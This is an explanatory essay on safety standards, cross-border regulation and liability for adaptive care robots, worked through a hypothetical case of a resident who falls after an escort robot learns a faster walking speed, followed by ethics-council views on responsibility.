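ISO 13482, from 2014, is the main international safety standard for care robots. It covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them, but not medical devices. It deals with hazards such as collisions, instability, unexpected starts and wrong autonomous decisions. Its revision widens the scope to service robots in general, so a buyer should ask which edition a certificate refers to.

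A certificate shows that a robot in a particular configuration met the requirements when the assessor examined it. The 2014 standard gives no procedure for deciding how much a robot may learn before someone must assess it again. This gap matters most when several small changes combine, such as when a robot comes closer and also moves faster. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point to ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risks throughout a system's life. That guidance can help a manufacturer organise retests, but it doesn't specify a safe approach distance for someone with a walking frame.

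Standards are voluntary in the EU, but manufacturers that follow an officially recognised one are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. EUROGIP notes that no recognised standards on AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers may use those recognised under the AI Act.

### Rules outside the European Union

The United States has the clearest procedure for approving learned changes in advance, but only for medical devices. In December 2022, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to authorise "predetermined change control plans", and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying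 again.

A plan for a gait-training robot might allow it to adapt its speed between 0.4 and 0.6 metres per second, provided each new version passes specified tests. A change to 0.65 would need a new application if it could significantly affect safety. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Both approaches resemble the home's adaptation budget, except that an outside body can review the limits before anyone uses the robot.

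The home's escort robot would probably not be a medical device in the United States either. If it worked in a federally certified nursing home, the home would still have to keep the building as free of accident hazards as possible and give residents adequate supervision. These general duties would cover the robot, but the home would have to decide how often to retest what the robot has learned.

Japan was an early user of ISO 13482. In 2014 Panasonic obtained certification for Resyone, a care bed that partly detaches to become a wheelchair. Since 2024, Japan has also allowed some care facilities to employ 0.9 care workers instead of one for every three residents, if they use monitoring sensors and other technology and show that care and working conditions haven't suffered. For 40 residents, that means 12 full-time posts instead of just over 13. A home that used this rule to cut its staff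 would have fewer people to supervise the technology.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI in listed fields, including healthcare and medical devices. As in Europe, the list may cover a robot that treats residents but not one that only escorts them.

In Great Britain, product liability still rests on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which lets a manufacturer argue that the defect didn't exist when it supplied the product. A manufacturer could use that defence if a robot learned a dangerous habit months later, but the resident's lawyer would reply that the robot could already learn the habit when it was supplied. Care regulations in England also require providers to make sure that equipment is safe and that staff use it safely. As a document published by the Northern Ireland Assembly sets out, the Windsor Framework keeps EU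 machinery rules in force in Northern Ireland, so the same robot may need to meet different rules in Belfast and Liverpool.

### A resident falls while following a faster robot

Suppose the robot arrives at the imaginary home, somewhere in the EU, in late January 2027 and walks with Mrs Hale at 0.5 metres per second. By June it has learned to walk at 0.65, which is below the manufacturer's cap of 0.8, partly because it recorded some of her neighbour's walks as hers. One morning she hurries to keep up, falls and breaks her hip.

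Four parties might be liable, for different reasons.

| Party | What Mrs Hale would have to show | Useful evidence | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The robot was defective and the defect caused the fall | January and June software, training data, risk assessment, falls in other homes | 0.65 is a normal speed, or she would have fallen anyway |
| Care provider | It failed to take reasonable care | Her care plan, earlier complaints, retest dates, staffing records | It followed the manufacturer's instructions and had no warning |
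| Care worker | She was personally careless | Her training, the alerts she saw, who approved the new speed | She was helping someone else, or nobody had taught her what to check |
| Family | They carelessly contributed to the danger | Account logs and messages to staff | They had no control over the speed |

The strongest claim is probably against the manufacturer, and the new EU Product Liability Directive makes it easier to bring. Mrs Hale doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The directive treats software as a product. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning and the needs of the people it is meant for, so a speed that suits most adults can still be unsafe in a robot sold to accompany frail ones.

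Under the old directive, the manufacturer could argue that the robot was safe on delivery, as it still can in Great Britain. The new directive largely removes that defence when the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. Its preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A robot that reached the market in November 2026 would still come under the old rules, so claims over two identical robots could fall under different rules depending on when each reached the market.

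The directive also makes it easier for Mrs Hale to prove her claim. If she presents enough facts to make it plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the robot was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. If her lawyer shows that the learning software changed its settings in a way the Machinery Regulation forbids, the manufacturer has to prove that the robot was not defective. The manufacturer can still argue that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defence.

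Delay could still defeat her claim. She has three years to bring it, counted from when she knew or should have known about the injury, the defect and who was responsible, but the robot's record of its safety decisions may be lost after one year. Her lawyer should therefore immediately ask the manufacturer and the home to preserve their records. Staff are right to roll the robot back to an earlier version after a fall, but somebody must save the June version first because the rollback may destroy the best evidence.

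She would also have to connect the speed to the fall, since people of her age fall on ordinary walks too. Suppose the manufacturer's data from many homes show one fall per 1,000 walks at 0.5 metres per second and three at 0.65. If the groups are otherwise alike, the share of falls at the higher speed that result from the extra speed is

(3 − 1) / 3 = 67%.

These figures are invented. Such a result would help her considerably in a court that decides on what is more likely than not. German judges normally have to be convinced, which is harder to do with statistics alone. At the lower rate, a home with 200 walks a week would see only one fall every five weeks, so it could need many months of its own records to detect the difference. The directive lets courts presume that a proven defect caused an injury if the injury is typical of that defect, and a fall while hurrying after a robot that is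 too fast seems a good example.

The claim against the home depends on what it knew and did. If a therapist had reported twice that Mrs Hale was struggling to keep up, and nobody slowed the robot, the home would have a weak defence. Repeating the acceptance test every month would be good evidence of care. The burden of proof differs between countries. German courts have placed it on the home when a resident fell during a movement staff were assisting, but generally not when she fell while walking alone. A court could treat a walk with a robot as either assisted or unassisted.

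The Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to bring claims against those who use AI carelessly, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims against homes therefore rest on ordinary national law. If both the robot's defect and the home's carelessness caused the fall, Mrs Hale can recover the full amount from the manufacturer, which can then seek a contribution from the home.

The care worker should rarely have to pay. In many countries the employer is liable for mistakes staff make at work, and often can't recover the money from them unless they were grossly careless. The facts could still count against her in a disciplinary hearing, more so if she approved 0.65 after reading a warning about Mrs Hale's hip than if she tapped "OK" on the twelfth request of a shift.

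Mrs Hale's son isn't liable for asking for quicker walks if the home made the decision. In a private home he might be, for example if he used his administrator password to raise the speed limit set for his mother despite a warning. The manufacturer might also blame Mrs Hale for hurrying. Carelessness on her part can reduce her compensation, but a designer should expect people to try to keep up with a guide.

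### Whether anyone is fairly responsible

A person can win compensation even if nobody deserved blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they could know and control what it would do. A learning machine forms some of its rules after it leaves the factory, so neither its maker nor its user can predict its behaviour. The machine isn't a moral agent, so nobody is left to blame. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept the gap.

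One reply is that people don't need to foresee the exact event. The manufacturer couldn't have known that the robot would confuse two residents' walks in May, but it could easily have known that a robot that learns speeds might learn one too fast for someone. The manufacturer could also have set a lower speed cap for Mrs Hale. Matthias's premise about control is false in this case, because the designers chose how much the robot could change.

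That reply works less well for harms that nobody had reason to expect. Suppose the manufacturer tested thoroughly, the home retested every month, and the robot still hurt someone in a way no expert had foreseen. Defenders of learning machines can say that this is an accident, like a rare side effect of a well-tested medicine. They can argue that choosing a reasonable risk isn't wrong, so there is no missing culprit. This is convincing only if the people exposed to the risk had agreed to it and benefited from it, and a resident who never wanted the robot might say she had done neither.

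Strict liability settles who pays without requiring proof of carelessness, but it doesn't give Mrs Hale an explanation or an apology, or stop people from looking for someone to punish. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over an automated system. In a care home, the blame would fall on the care worker on duty.

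Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci therefore treat the gap as several separate problems, including who deserves blame, who must explain what happened and who has a duty to prevent it. The home can do most about the last two, by naming the person who checks the speeds the robot has learned each month and by requiring the supplier by contract to explain any serious incident.

Compensation law also doesn't cover many of the harms that adaptive robots are likely to cause. The new directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. If a robot rushed or pestered a resident every day for six months without making her ill, she would get no compensation under the directive.

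### What the German and Austrian ethics bodies recommend

The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for Good Care* (2020) argues that only people, not robots, can be responsible. A learning robot may find unexpected ways to reach a goal, but it can't responsibly choose the goal. The council worries that responsibility will erode when designers, companies, care homes and staff all share it. It wants the person or institution responsible for a robot's proper use to be clear at all times.

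The council recommends strict rules for production, approval and use, and an emergency shutdown that someone checks in practice. Victims should receive reliable compensation, for example through liability that companies can't disclaim, rules on the burden of proof, and insurance. Homes should maintain, check and update their robots, and keep reviewing whether each resident still needs one. The new directive has since introduced much of what the council wanted on manufacturers' liability and proof. It doesn't require manufacturers or homes to carry insurance, so a resident with a strong claim against a bankrupt robot company may still receive nothing.

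The Austrian Bioethics Commission's *Robots in the Care of Older People* (2018) deliberately omits liability law and focuses on who controls the robot. It considers robots that switch off a forgotten hot plate or stop someone from pouring a third glass of wine. The commission judges these restrictions by whether the person agreed to them and can change them. It warns that technical control can be harder to understand than a strict nurse's control, because it operates without the person's knowledge.

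The commission wants users and carers to be able to adapt robots easily to changing needs, and developers to design robots that work together with a human carer. It also wants residents to be able to refuse a robot's help, but notes that refusing is harder in an institution than at home, because social pressure grows once robots are widely used.

The commission also asks who is responsible for making sure that a person with dementia takes her medicine after a robot has reminded her. It doesn't answer this, but points out that the problem arises only if no human carer checks as well. A care home can settle the question before it starts using the robot by writing a carer's name next to each reminder that must not fail.
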